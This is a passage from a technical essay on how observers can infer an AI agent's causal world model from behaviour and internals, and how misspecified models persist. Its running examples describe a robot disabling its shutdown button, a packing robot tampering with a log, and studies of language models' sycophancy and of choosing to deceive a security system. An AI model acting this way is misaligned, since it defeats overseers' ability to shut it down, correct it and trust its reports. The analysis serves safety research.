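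If the robot believes it would have finished its work, leaving the button alone is now worth 10, and it will stop disabling the button. But if it believes that a press also cancels the job through a separate signal, which disabling the button also blocks, leaving the button alone is still worth only 8, and the robot will keep disabling it. Both robots are grounded, so the observer can't tell which one is on the factory floor. The experienced robot, which has no variable for shutdown, would also keep disabling the button, so the observer couldn't tell a missing variable from an extra arrow even by watching what happens next.

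### Two models that fit the same patients

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. A patient's health depends on the treatment and on whether their blood pressure is on target. The AI has learned exactly how patients fare under each treatment, and its owners now want to use it on people who take a second drug that always puts blood pressure on target.

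The table lists five equally common types of patient. Each pair of entries shows whether the patient is healthy after treatment 0 and after treatment 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without the second drug | In the records | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on target | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | off target | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
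| 3 | off target | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | on target | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | off target | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share healthy | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models reproduce the records perfectly. They match on types 1 and 4, for whom the second drug changes nothing, and differ on the rest. For the new patients, an AI would choose treatment 1 if it had model A and treatment 0 if it had model B.

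The theorem gives the full range of possible beliefs. Patients who are on target and healthy make up 0.4 of the total under treatment 1 and 0.2 under treatment 0. Off-target patients make up 0.6 of the total, and the agent may believe anything about them. The preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore at least 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, and the gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both limits are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Model B reaches the first limit.

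### What tightens or loosens the bounds

A lower limit of −1 means that the records carry no information about the choice. Changing the assumptions moves the limits as follows.

| What the observer assumes about the AI | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It is grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be off by 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a hidden goal that usually matches recorded health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
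| It knows only that 90% of new patients are on target | −0.55 | −1 |
| It knows only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the AI is approximately grounded, meaning that its distribution for a treatment can be turned into the true one by moving at most a tenth of the probability. Bellot and colleagues estimated these limits by random sampling. Their figures are slightly optimistic, because moving the full tenth in the worst direction for both treatments gives −0.6 and −0.9.

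In the third row, the AI has its own notion of health. Of the patients with on-target blood pressure who are recorded as healthy, it classifies at least 90 per cent as healthy too, but it may classify patients recorded as ill as either healthy or ill. The first limit is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. Raising the 90 per cent to 100 would only raise this limit to −0.6. If the observer knows nothing about how the hidden goal relates to the recorded one, as with a packing robot that might value either boxes or the number in a log, both limits fall to −1.

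The last row illustrates another theorem. If the agent knows that the causes of a variable have changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain. A robot told only that "the shutdown system has been altered" might conclude that the button does nothing, or that disabling it no longer works. Data from the new environment help a little, as the fourth row shows for patients with on-target blood pressure.

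Experience of more environments can narrow the range of beliefs the AI might hold about a new situation that changes several things at once. Suppose the new patients take the second drug and follow a set diet, and the AI has already treated many people who took the drug with no diet set. If 90 per cent of those people happened to follow the diet anyway, the AI's beliefs are undetermined only for the remaining 10 per cent.

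Knowledge of the causal structure can help more. If the AI believes that blood pressure and health have no hidden common cause, it can treat patients with on-target blood pressure as representative of everyone. Half of them are healthy after treatment 0 and all of them after treatment 1, so it must choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues derive tighter limits from a milder assumption, that there is no hidden common cause once a third variable is taken into account. But the assumption has to be true of the AI's model as well as of the patients, and Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the AI about it. An analyst who relies on it to find the agent's graph is therefore assuming part of that graph.

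Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent believes that a person would have fared differently as a member of another group, a common test of fairness. However the agent behaves, an observer can't rule out that it believes the person would have fared the same.

Bellot and colleagues set aside what an AI system says about its own plans, because its words may not match its actions.

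### Reading beliefs from choices

An analyst who can choose the agent's options and data can learn much more. Ellis and Thysen illustrate this with a firm that wants to hire productive workers and uses its records to estimate how productive each type of worker will be. The records also include each worker's ability and education, and the analyst wants to know whether the firm thinks education causes productivity.

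The analyst offers the firm pairs of equally educated worker types, in records where education is unrelated to everything else. If the firm hires each type half the time in every such pair, it must believe that every causal chain from hiring to productivity runs through education. If it ever favours one type, it must believe that some chain does not.

The same test could separate the experienced robot from one that has learned how its button works. Suppose disabling the button takes no time or effort. The analyst gives the robot records in which it finishes its task more often after disabling the button, but shutdowns are unrelated to its action and its success. A robot that models the button as affecting success only through shutdown has no reason to prefer either action. The experienced robot disables the button because it chooses only by how often each action was followed by a finished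 task.

An observer can infer the order of an agent's causal chain by comparing its behaviour after it learns from different sets of records. Suppose that a firm believes in the chain hiring → education → ability → productivity, and that its records contain equal numbers of two worker types. In the first set of records, the chain is correct, and each step raises the chance of a high value at the next from 20 to 80 per cent. The better type is about 22 percentage points more likely to be productive, and the firm estimates this correctly. In the second set, education and ability have swapped places. The true difference is still 22 points, but the firm, using the wrong order, estimates only about 8. It therefore favours the better type less strongly than it did with the first set, which reveals the order it believes in.

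Ellis and Thysen prove that such choices identify every chain that the agent could not shorten by skipping a step. Variables on no chain from the decision to the outcome cannot be identified from them. The theorem assumes that choice frequencies follow a formula called the logit rule, and that whenever two variables cause a third, one of the two also causes the other. The robot's full graph breaks the second assumption, because Decision and Press both cause Shutdown but no arrow connects Decision and Press. To apply the theorem, an analyst would have to leave Press out of the graph.

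Halpern and Piermont use indifference to identify individual causal beliefs. Suppose an engineer offers to keep the robot's power on by hand after the robot disables the button. A robot that expects to keep running anyway is indifferent to the offer, whereas one that thinks the button might still work wants the help. In general, if adding "and set Z to z" to an action makes no difference to the agent, the analyst infers that the agent expects the action to result in Z = z.

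An agent can also be indifferent because it doesn't care about Z. The robot has no preference about its lamp, so it would be indifferent to any offer to hold the lamp on or off. The analyst would then learn nothing about what the robot thinks controls the lamp. Halpern and Piermont prove that preferences identify the causal model exactly when this never happens, so that only one value of each variable passes the test. Their axioms require the agent to be certain of its causal equations and unsure only about background factors, which excludes an agent that is undecided between two graphs. The analyst also needs the agent's ranking of all interventions, but a policy reveals only the intervention the agent likes best.

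Richens and colleagues also give a variant of the result about agents with many goals that makes a weaker assumption. The agent's policy must be nearly optimal according to the agent's own world model, but not necessarily in reality. The same betting procedure then recovers the probabilities in that model, with the same error bound.

For example, suppose a robot bets on how many of 100 presses of a worn button will shut it down. It switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 5, although the true rate is 20 in 100. The robot is incompetent under the original assumption, but under the new one it believes that a press works 5 per cent of the time. The analyst doesn't need a complete ranking of actions or perfect planning, but must assume that the robot acts on a model at all. Richens and colleagues point out, in discussing older results of this type, that an analyst can fit beliefs and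 a utility function even to a policy that acts at random.

### Changing how the button works

Kenton and colleagues propose a test close to ordinary experimental practice. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

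Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse goes right because that gets the cheese with probability 0.7, compared with 0.3 for going left. If the researchers usually put the cheese on the left and give the mouse time to learn, it should go left. It should also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but they make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.

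Each of these is a mechanism intervention, a lasting change in how a variable depends on its causes, which the agent can learn about before it chooses its policy. Moving the mouse by hand once is an ordinary intervention, which the mouse has no chance to adapt to. A further experiment tests whether the mouse values a position for its own sake. If the mouse values positions only for the cheese, it should stop adapting to the ice when the researchers make the chance of finding cheese the same in every position.

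A similar series of experiments would work for the shutdown robot. In the last row, a second robot finishes the job after any shutdown, and the first robot still gets the full reward.

| What the researcher changes | Expected utility, leave | Expected utility, disable | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 9 | disable |
| The button no longer has power | 10 | 9 | leave |
| Disabling the button no longer works | 8 | 7 | leave |
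| A second robot finishes the job | 10 | 9 | leave |

Whether the robot adapts depends on how it learns of the change. If the researcher shows it the results of many runs after each change, even the experienced robot will adapt. If the researcher only tells the robot about the change, or lets it watch the engineer pull out the cable once, only a robot with a shutdown variable will adapt. Telling the agent about a change is therefore the better way to test whether its graph contains shutdown, while showing it many runs is the better way to test whether it will learn to resist shutdown. Højmark and colleagues used the telling method when they planted documents about graders in language models.

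The researcher can test whether the robot values staying switched on for its own sake by arranging for a second robot to finish the job and also varying the news about the button. The news should then make no difference to a robot that cares only about the task. If it still changes what the robot does, shutdown matters to the robot in some other way.

A robot that ignores the news may have no variable for shutdown, or it may have misunderstood or disbelieved what it heard. The researcher can check for the second possibility by asking the robot to predict what a press would now do. The change also has to be large enough to alter the best choice. For example, if the press probability rose only from 0.2 to 0.3, every version of the robot would still disable the button.

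Kenton and colleagues note that a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually fails their test after training, because it no longer adapts. The policy together with its training process passes, since training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy. Similarly, a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its designers. A language model with fixed weights might still pass if it adapts to information in its prompt about the button.

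They prove that, under five assumptions, their algorithm recovers the correct influence diagram from such experiments, including which variables are decisions and which are utilities. One assumption is that agents respond optimally to every mechanism intervention. This excludes agents with false beliefs, so the algorithm recovers the structure of the real situation. If a change to the button should alter the policy but doesn't, an analyst can infer that the agent's graph may differ from the real one at that point.

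### Looking for a variable inside the network

Researchers with access to an AI system's internals can look for a variable directly. The simplest method is probing, in which they record the network's internal activity on many inputs and train a small classifier to predict from it whether, for example, the shutdown button has power. A successful probe shows that the activity carries this information, but that is weak evidence about the agent's graph. If the prompt mentions the button's power, the network is likely to retain some trace of that information whether or not it affects the agent's choice.

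To test whether the network uses the information, researchers must intervene on its activity. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a technique for doing this in neural networks, called an interchange intervention. The researcher starts with a small causal model of what the network might be computing and a guess about which part of the network's activity represents each variable. The researcher then runs the network on one input, replaces the part thought to represent a variable with the corresponding activity from a second input, and compares the output with the small model's prediction for the same swap.

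Suppose that the small model disables the button only if it has power and the press probability is above 0.1.

| | Button has power | Press probability | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | no | 0.2 | leave |
| Second input | yes | 0.05 | leave |
| First input, with "has power" from the second | yes | 0.2 | disable |

The network doesn't disable the button on either input alone. If it does so after the swap, the researcher can't have merely copied a decision from one run to the other. The swapped activity must represent something that combines with the press probability as "has power" does in the small model. If the network represented only its expected completion rate, as the experienced robot does, swapping in the second input's rate of 95 per cent would make leaving the button alone worth 9.5, and the network would still leave it alone.

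If the predictions hold for all pairs of inputs, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network, in the sense used earlier for coarse and detailed models. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report how often the predictions are right. They also have to find the relevant activity, and a flexible enough search may find a pattern that produces the right outputs when swapped but has little effect when the network runs normally.

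### A language model's map of a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried several of these methods on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model was given each complete maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from empty grids to ones full of walls.

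The researchers probed a middle layer just before the model began to reason, to predict what each square of the maze contained. A small neural network classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. On 11 × 11 mazes it reached 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model stores the map in a nonlinear form, though the stronger probe may have computed part of the map itself. The decoded maps placed the player and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but were less reliable about walls.

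They then tested whether the model acted on the decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on that map. Of its mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that many of its errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

That is suggestive, but the real maze predicted the model's moves somewhat better than the decoded one did, and about 87 per cent of the moves were optimal in the real maze. Chance would also explain some of the matches, because an open grid often has two good moves out of four. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit than the real maze gave by allowing several candidate positions for the player and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

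Their intervention was less successful. They replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the player or the goal had moved, which is close to an interchange intervention. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at the text of the maze or immediately before the answer. Replacing the activity at the text of the maze in every layer is much like showing the model another maze. Changing single layers at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. So the probes found a rough map, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

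The results also depend on when researchers probe the model. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while a probe for the model's next move improved from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. A variable that seems to be missing just before an action may have been used earlier.

The study's clearest evidence about a causal link came from behaviour. In one set of mazes, the model needed a key to get through a locked door, and it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards it. The fall from 100 to 17 per cent shows that the model mostly treated the key as a means of opening the door. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it still sometimes went to the key because it had learned from text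 about games to associate keys with progress.

An earlier experiment on a simpler system gave stronger evidence linking a decoded variable to behaviour. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, a language model trained to predict Othello moves developed an internal representation of the board that influenced its predictions.

### Who supplies the variables?

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the maze, for example, they trained the probe on labels for the walls, player and goal. A probe for Shutdown likewise needs examples labelled "shutdown" and "no shutdown". It may succeed even if the network itself doesn't represent this distinction, by combining other things that the network represents. Richens and colleagues object that supervised probes therefore leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe, or partly in each.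 Some methods find recurring patterns of activity without labels, but a person still has to decide what each pattern means.

Richens and colleagues also suspect that using interventions to prove a network has a world model is circular. The researcher changes an internal variable and expects the agent to respond sensibly, but only an agent that already has a causal model would do so, so the test presupposes what it is meant to prove. The objection seems weaker when the researcher is choosing between two candidate graphs, because the network could respond as either one predicts, or as neither does. It still implies that an agent that has a shutdown variable but plans poorly might fail the test.

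Learning the variables from data only partly solves the problem. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, warn against taking the right variables for granted and survey what data can identify. Often, several sets of variables fit the data equally well. Two models of a table with a red and a blue block might swap which variable stores which block and still make the same predictions, which is harmless once somebody has matched the labels. Under weaker assumptions, each recovered variable may be a mixture of the real ones. If the agent's model had two different mixtures of Shutdown and Lamp in place of the separate variables, each mixture would seem to carry an incentive, as happened when the designer merged Lamp and Press.

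An analyst can guard against this by writing down several candidate graphs, some with Shutdown and some without, and running experiments for which they predict different results. This can rule out wrong graphs, but it can't identify the right one if the analyst left it off the list.

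## Whether experience corrects a wrong world model

The fatalistic robot believes that it finishes its task 80 per cent of the time whatever it does, so it always leaves the shutdown button alone. It then finishes 80 per cent of the time, as it expected. It would finish every time if it disabled the button, but it won't discover this however many times it leaves the button alone.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

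Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which every agent does what is best given its beliefs and the results never contradict those beliefs. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) traces the concept to Pierpaolo Battigalli in 1987 and to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1993.

*Unintended Consequences* gives the example of a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. Skipping the ritual once would refute the belief. The paper's agents value information and will give something up to run an experiment if they expect to learn from it, but the tribe is certain of its theory, so it expects to learn nothing by skipping the ritual.

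Suppose the robot acts at random often enough during training that it disables the button 10 per cent of the time. What it learns depends on which models it can represent. One learner keeps a separate task completion rate for each action. Another can only estimate a single rate for all actions, because none of its models include a link from its action to the task.

| Learner | Completion rate, leave | Completion rate, disable | Expected utility, leave | Expected utility, disable | Choice |
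|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rates | 80% | 100% | 8 | 9 | disable |
| Single rate | 82% | 82% | 8.2 | 7.2 | leave |

The second learner's 82 per cent is a pooled average, 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 100. If it disabled the button half the time, the average would rise to 90 per cent, but disabling would still look worse by 1. More exploration won't correct its model, because the model is misspecified. This suits a designer who wants the button left alone, but a robot that can't learn how its actions affect its work may not be very useful.

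### Fitting a wrong graph to correct data

An agent can have all the right variables and unlimited data and still go wrong. Spiegler (2014), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, studies agents who fit a wrong causal graph G to the true long-run distribution p. Their beliefs are

$$p_G(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i p\left(x_i \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}\right),$$

where pa(i) stands for the parents of variable i in G. The agent gets every factor in the product right. If G omits or reverses an arrow, the product can still differ from p.

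In one of Spiegler's examples, a government chooses between austerity and expansion. Growth is high with probability one half whatever the government does, and public debt is high only if the government expands and growth is low. The true graph is therefore Policy → Debt ← Growth. The government believes the graph is Policy → Debt → Growth, so it thinks debt holds back growth. Suppose it values the social programmes that come with expansion at 0.4 and high growth at 1.

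| Past policy | Believed chance of high growth, austerity | Believed chance of high growth, expansion | Value of austerity | Value of expansion | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always austerity | 50% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.65 | expansion |
| Expansion 75% of the time | 80% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 | either |
| Almost always expansion | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0.9 | austerity |

After years of expansion, debt is low almost only when growth is high. The government concludes that low debt practically guarantees growth, and turns to austerity. After years of austerity, debt is low whether growth is high or low, so low debt looks less valuable and the government returns to expansion. Its beliefs and behaviour are in balance only if it expands 75 per cent of the time. If it used the true graph, it would always expand, because expansion is worth 0.9 and austerity 0.5.

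At the 75 per cent mix, the government's forecasts average 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 per cent, which is correct. Spiegler proves in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* that an agent's average forecasts are correct for every true distribution if and only if its graph directly links any two variables that it shows as direct causes of a third. The government's graph meets this condition because none of its variables has two direct causes. An auditor who looked only at average forecasts would miss the government's error. Checking the forecasts separately for each policy would reveal it, but a government that fits only the links in its own graph never makes that comparison.

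Spiegler notes that an agent whose graph contains all the true arrows and some extra ones still ends up with correct beliefs, because it learns from the data that the extra arrows have no effect.

Leaving out a variable can produce an error that only a change of behaviour would reveal. *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations* (Schumacher and Thysen, 2022) describes a marketer who makes cold calls. The calls inform customers but damage the firm's reputation, which her causal graph omits. As long as she keeps calling, she predicts sales correctly. But she overestimates how far sales would fall if she stopped, because she doesn't foresee that the reputation would recover. Her employer has little reason to correct her, since the error makes her willing to make the calls for a smaller bonus.

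### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general definition of where a learner with a misspecified model can settle. For a single agent that observes nothing before it acts, the definition has four steps:

1. Fix a policy σ, which takes action x with probability σ(x). The environment then produces consequences Y with the true distribution Q(Y | x).
2. Compare the truth with each model $Q_\theta$ that the agent can represent, using
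$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\,E_{Q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\ln\frac{Q(Y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(Y\mid x)}\right].$$
3. Keep only the models with the smallest K, which fit best.
4. The policy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that gives all its probability to those models.

The expectation in the second step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. It is the right measure for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, because after t observations the odds on the worse of two models are multiplied by roughly $e^{-t\Delta}$, where Δ is the difference in K. The agent therefore becomes almost certain of its best model, even if that model is poor. If Δ is only 0.01, a thousand observations reduce the odds on the worse model about 22,000-fold.

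K weights each action by how often the agent takes it, so actions the agent never takes don't constrain its beliefs. If the true process is among the agent's models, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is therefore a self-confirming equilibrium. If the true process isn't among them, the agent's beliefs can stay wrong however much it experiments. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

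In one of their examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Students' results are independent random draws, so a student who does badly will usually do better next time, and one who does well will usually do worse. The instructor's model does not account for this regression to the mean. She keeps seeing the results of both praise and criticism, yet still concludes that criticism improves performance and praise harms it.

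A wrong model can still lead to the right choice. Esponda and Pouzo also consider two workers who misunderstand a progressive income tax. One thinks that the tax on an extra pound equals the average rate, and works too much. The other fits a straight line to taxes and income. The tax schedule isn't a straight line, but the fitted line has the right slope at the worker's usual income, so this worker puts in the right amount of effort.

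*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) also covers behaviour that never settles. It defines the largest set of actions in which each action is optimal under some belief that best fits the data produced by actions in the set. Every action that a learner takes infinitely often belongs to this set.

### A model of sycophancy

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to language models. They argue that sycophancy, hallucination and deception persist because AI systems act rationally on misspecified world models, and that better rewards may not be enough to stop these behaviors.

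In their account of sycophancy, a user says something false and an assistant either agrees or corrects the user. The user then approves or disapproves. Let $p_S$ be the true probability of approval for agreeing and $p_H$ the probability for correcting. The assistant's world model has a single parameter θ. It assumes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a user who likes both responses or neither. If the assistant agrees a fraction π of the time, its best-fitting parameter is

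$$\theta^*=\pi p_S+(1-\pi)(1-p_H),$$

and it prefers to agree whenever θ\* is above 0.5. There are four main cases.

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Assistant with one parameter | Assistant with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Corrects | Corrects |
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Agrees | Agrees |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Can settle on either | Chooses the more popular response |
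| Below 50% | Below 50% | Keeps switching | Chooses the more popular response |

Suppose users approve of agreement 60 per cent of the time and of correction 90 per cent of the time. An assistant that has always agreed estimates θ at 0.6 and infers that correcting would succeed only 40 per cent of the time, so it keeps agreeing. If the figures are instead 20 and 40 per cent, an assistant that has always agreed infers that correcting would succeed 80 per cent of the time and switches to correcting. Once its data come from correcting, it infers that agreeing would succeed 60 per cent of the time and switches back.

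Xu and colleagues say that this last case has no equilibrium, but they consider only policies that always take the same action. Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists if the agent can mix its actions. In the mixed equilibrium for this case, the assistant agrees a quarter of the time. An assistant with a long memory would keep switching, but the share of the time it agrees would approach a quarter.

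The same mathematics applies to hallucination if the two responses are a fluent falsehood and a less fluent truth. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding honesty more than sycophancy is not enough to rule out sycophancy. Honest responses must receive approval more than half the time, and sycophantic responses less than half the time. The 50 per cent threshold comes from their choice of θ and 1 − θ, and another misspecified model would have a different threshold or none.

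In a model of deception, an agent can report honestly for a sure payoff of 10, or try to exploit a security system for 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is caught. Exploiting is worthwhile if the risk of detection is below 0.45. The agent can only believe that the risk lies within some interval. If the whole interval is below 0.45, the agent exploits forever, even if the system catches it every time. If the whole interval is above 0.45, it never tries. If the interval includes values on both sides of 0.45 and the true risk is above 0.45, an agent that exploits will learn to stop. An agent that reports honestly gets no evidence about the risk, so it could still try exploiting if it believes the risk is low.

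### What the experiments show

Xu and colleagues tested both models on six language models from 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. They didn't train the models. Each prompt listed the last ten interactions with their results, and the model used these to choose its next action.

In the sycophancy experiment, the user made false claims, for example that the earth is flat, and the model had to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score". The researchers tried a 10 × 10 grid of approval probabilities, with 50 steps per run and ten runs per setting. They measured behaviour over roughly the last ten steps.

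The results resembled the predictions. The median rate of agreement was near zero when only correcting users won their approval more than half the time, and the models almost always agreed when only agreeing won it that often. Results varied widely between runs when users usually approved of both responses. The models switched between agreeing and correcting most often when users usually disapproved of both.

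This pattern fits the one-parameter model, but it also fits simpler explanations. An assistant that repeats a response after approval and switches after disapproval would switch often if users liked neither response and make long runs of one response if they liked both. An assistant with a good model but a short memory might do the same. If it agreed with users in all ten of the interactions it can see, and they mostly approved, it has no recent evidence about what happens when it corrects them.

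Xu and colleagues assume that the misspecification comes from instruction tuning and from training on human feedback, which lead models to equate user satisfaction with agreement. But that is only a starting belief, which evidence could change, whereas the theory requires that the models be unable to represent both responses as popular. In the experiment, nobody asked the models to estimate how likely each response was to win approval, and nobody examined their internals.

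A better test would show the model a longer record in which the two explanations favour different actions. Suppose the model has agreed with the user 90 times, winning approval for 54 of them, and corrected the user 10 times, winning approval for 9. An assistant with one parameter would set θ at (54 + 1) / 100 = 0.55 and agree. An assistant that kept separate estimates would see a 60 per cent approval rate for agreeing and 90 per cent for correcting, and would correct the user.

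The deception experiment used the same six models, 11 levels of true risk from 0 to 1, and three system prompts. The models exploited the system nearly 100 per cent of the time with the overconfident prompt, even when detection was almost certain, and almost never with the pessimistic prompt, even at zero risk. With the third prompt, which allowed risk estimates between 0.1 and 0.6, the rates were in between and fell as the true risk rose.

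The overconfident prompt gave the model a risk estimate below 10 per cent and added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic prompt gave an estimate above 90 per cent. The experiment shows that these models will follow an instruction to hold a belief despite contrary results. Xu and colleagues present it as evidence that an agent's priors determine its safety, but it doesn't show that training gives a model beliefs it can't revise.

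### Engineering the agent's model

Xu and colleagues propose "Subjective Model Engineering", which means designing the agent so that it can't form the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. They suggest a separate risk-assessing module that can't output a risk estimate below some minimum, training data with many examples of failure and caution, and removing circuits that represent optimistic estimates.

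Limiting an agent's beliefs is attractive because the limit would still apply in new situations, whereas rewards have to be right in each one. In a small example, the robot that can only estimate a single completion rate leaves the button alone however much it explores, without anyone having to penalise it for disabling the button.

But the limit has to take rewards into account after all. In the deception game, the risk that makes exploitation unattractive is

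$$p_{critical}=\frac{V_S-V_H}{V_S-V_F},$$

where $V_S$, $V_H$ and $V_F$ are the payoffs for successful deception, honesty and detection. With the experiment's payoffs this is 0.45, so a floor of 0.5 keeps the agent honest. If successful deception paid 1,000 instead of 100, the critical risk would be 0.9 and the same agent would deceive. The floor also applies only to actions that the module recognises as deceptive.

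Training may also bypass the limit. A policy that learns directly which actions earn the most can end up deceiving without estimating the risk at all, much as the experienced robot disables its button without knowing what the button is for. Making the agent overestimate a risk also reduces its performance whenever the true risk is low, so there will be some pressure to remove the limit. The proposal seems most promising where a designer can build the world model by hand and make sure the agent uses it to choose its actions, which is not the case with language models.

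### When the agent needs a new variable

So far, the learner has kept the same set of models. Bayes' rule cannot be applied after an event that all of those models rule out, because the agent would have to divide by zero. *Unintended Consequences* handles this with a conditional probability system, which assigns a probability distribution to every non-empty set of possible models. When the evidence eliminates every model the agent believed in, the agent adopts the distribution for those that remain. The analyst supplies these fallback beliefs, and the agent need not be aware of them in advance.

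The paper's example is a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. His model has no variable for breeding snakes, and he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. People breed cobras for the money, some of the snakes escape, and he ends up with more cobras than before and a utility of −5. His model ruled out this result, so he adopts one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty. Unlike the tribe, he happens to prefer the action that exposes his mistake.

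The optimistic robot is in the same position as the governor. It believes that it always finishes, so its model rules out a shutdown, and the first one forces it to find another model. The fatalistic robot expects to fail one time in five, so it attributes the same shutdown to chance. An agent whose model allows for chance may never be prompted to look for a missing variable.

Such an agent can even switch between its original models forever. In another of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between left and right. It considers two models that disagree about which action is better. In each, the better action succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. In reality, both succeed half the time. When the agent keeps choosing right, it succeeds half the time, as it would expect if left were better, so it switches to left. Left also succeeds half the time, so it switches back.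 It never considers a third model because no single result rules out either of the first two.

An agent could also suspect that its models are incomplete. *Unintended Consequences* represents this by giving each action a probability of revealing something unforeseen, and giving such discoveries a value. Suppose, counting only one episode, that the fatalistic robot sees a 10 per cent chance of a discovery if it disables the button and none if it leaves the button alone. If it values a discovery at 20 and expects 7 from disabling the button without one, the expected value of disabling it is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3. The robot expects 8 from leaving the button alone, so the value it places on discovery is enough to make it try disabling the button.

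Formenti considers agents who choose cautiously because they fear that all their models are wrong. He finds that more informative feedback narrows the range of behaviour that can persist, but more caution does not consistently do so.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent's goal can become undefined when its world model changes to a new set of variables. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the agent's model of what exists. If the goal refers to the movement of atoms and the agent's new model of physics has no atoms, the agent needs some way to translate the goal.

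De Blanc's method looks for a map φ that assigns to each state in the new model a probability distribution over states in the old one. The agent then values a new state s′ at

$$U_{new}(s')=\sum_s \phi(s\mid s')\,U_{old}(s).$$

The method finds φ together with a map in the other direction, adjusting both until each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the original model. The two models should also predict the same readings from the agent's sensors.

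De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope. He describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

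The method preserves the structure of the old model, which may not be what the designer cares about. Suppose the optimistic robot discovers its shutdown button after some failures have taught it to distinguish "finished" from "unfinished". "Shut down by a human" most closely resembles "unfinished", so the translated goal gives shutdown a value of 0. The robot now knows that people can switch it off, but it values a legitimate shutdown no more than a breakdown.

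For the packing robot, the difficult state is a full log with no packed boxes. Its old model treated boxes and log as a single variable, Success. If its sensors show only the log, this state looks like success and gets the value of success, and if they show only the boxes, it looks like failure. If they show both, the old model has no matching state, and φ may assign success some intermediate probability. The robot then tampers if that probability is above 0.8, the same threshold as when it was unsure what success meant.

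An agent whose goal is the reward signal itself avoids the crisis, because the signal means the same thing in every model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants, and the agent may manipulate it. When such an agent discovers how the counter works, its goal stays the same, but it gains a new way to achieve it.

### When the button or the counter becomes a variable

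The effect of a new variable depends on what the agent was doing without it. The table describes agents whose new beliefs are correct and whose learning algorithms let them act on those beliefs.

| Agent | What it discovers | What changes |
|---|---|---|
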